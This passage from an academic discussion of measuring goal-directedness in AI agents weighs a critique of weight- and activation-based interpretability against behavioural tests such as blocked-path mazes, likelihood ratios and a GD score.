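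They also doubt that looking inside a system solves the problem, because different networks can pursue the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This shows that raw weights can be hard to read, but it is weak evidence against looking at activations within a single network. Researchers have read the Sokoban agent's planned routes from its activations and changed its behaviour by editing them. Arghal and colleagues, who cite this critique, also combine behavioural tests with an examination of activations. But someone still has to decide which internal pattern counts as a goal.

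Several conclusions hold even if Rajcic and Søgaard are entirely right. The lookup baseline still fails on the distant obstacles where Agent A succeeds. Agent A gets round 91% of those closures, and a tester can reasonably expect similar results on new mazes from the same generator. If moving the exit changes the agent's route, that remains true whatever we call the cause. The likelihood ratio is also still valid as a comparison between two named explanations. Orseau and colleagues already describe their probabilities as subjective and dependent on the observer's background knowledge.

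The claim that the agent has one particular goal, regardless of how anyone describes it, would not hold. A GD score of 0.93 also could not be treated as a property of the agent alone, since it depends on the chosen task, the random baseline and how the tester divides the task into steps. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful in appropriate settings if researchers state their assumptions. For a blocked-path test, this means naming the rival next to every ratio, because two testers with different rivals can get different ratios from the same detour without either making a mistake.
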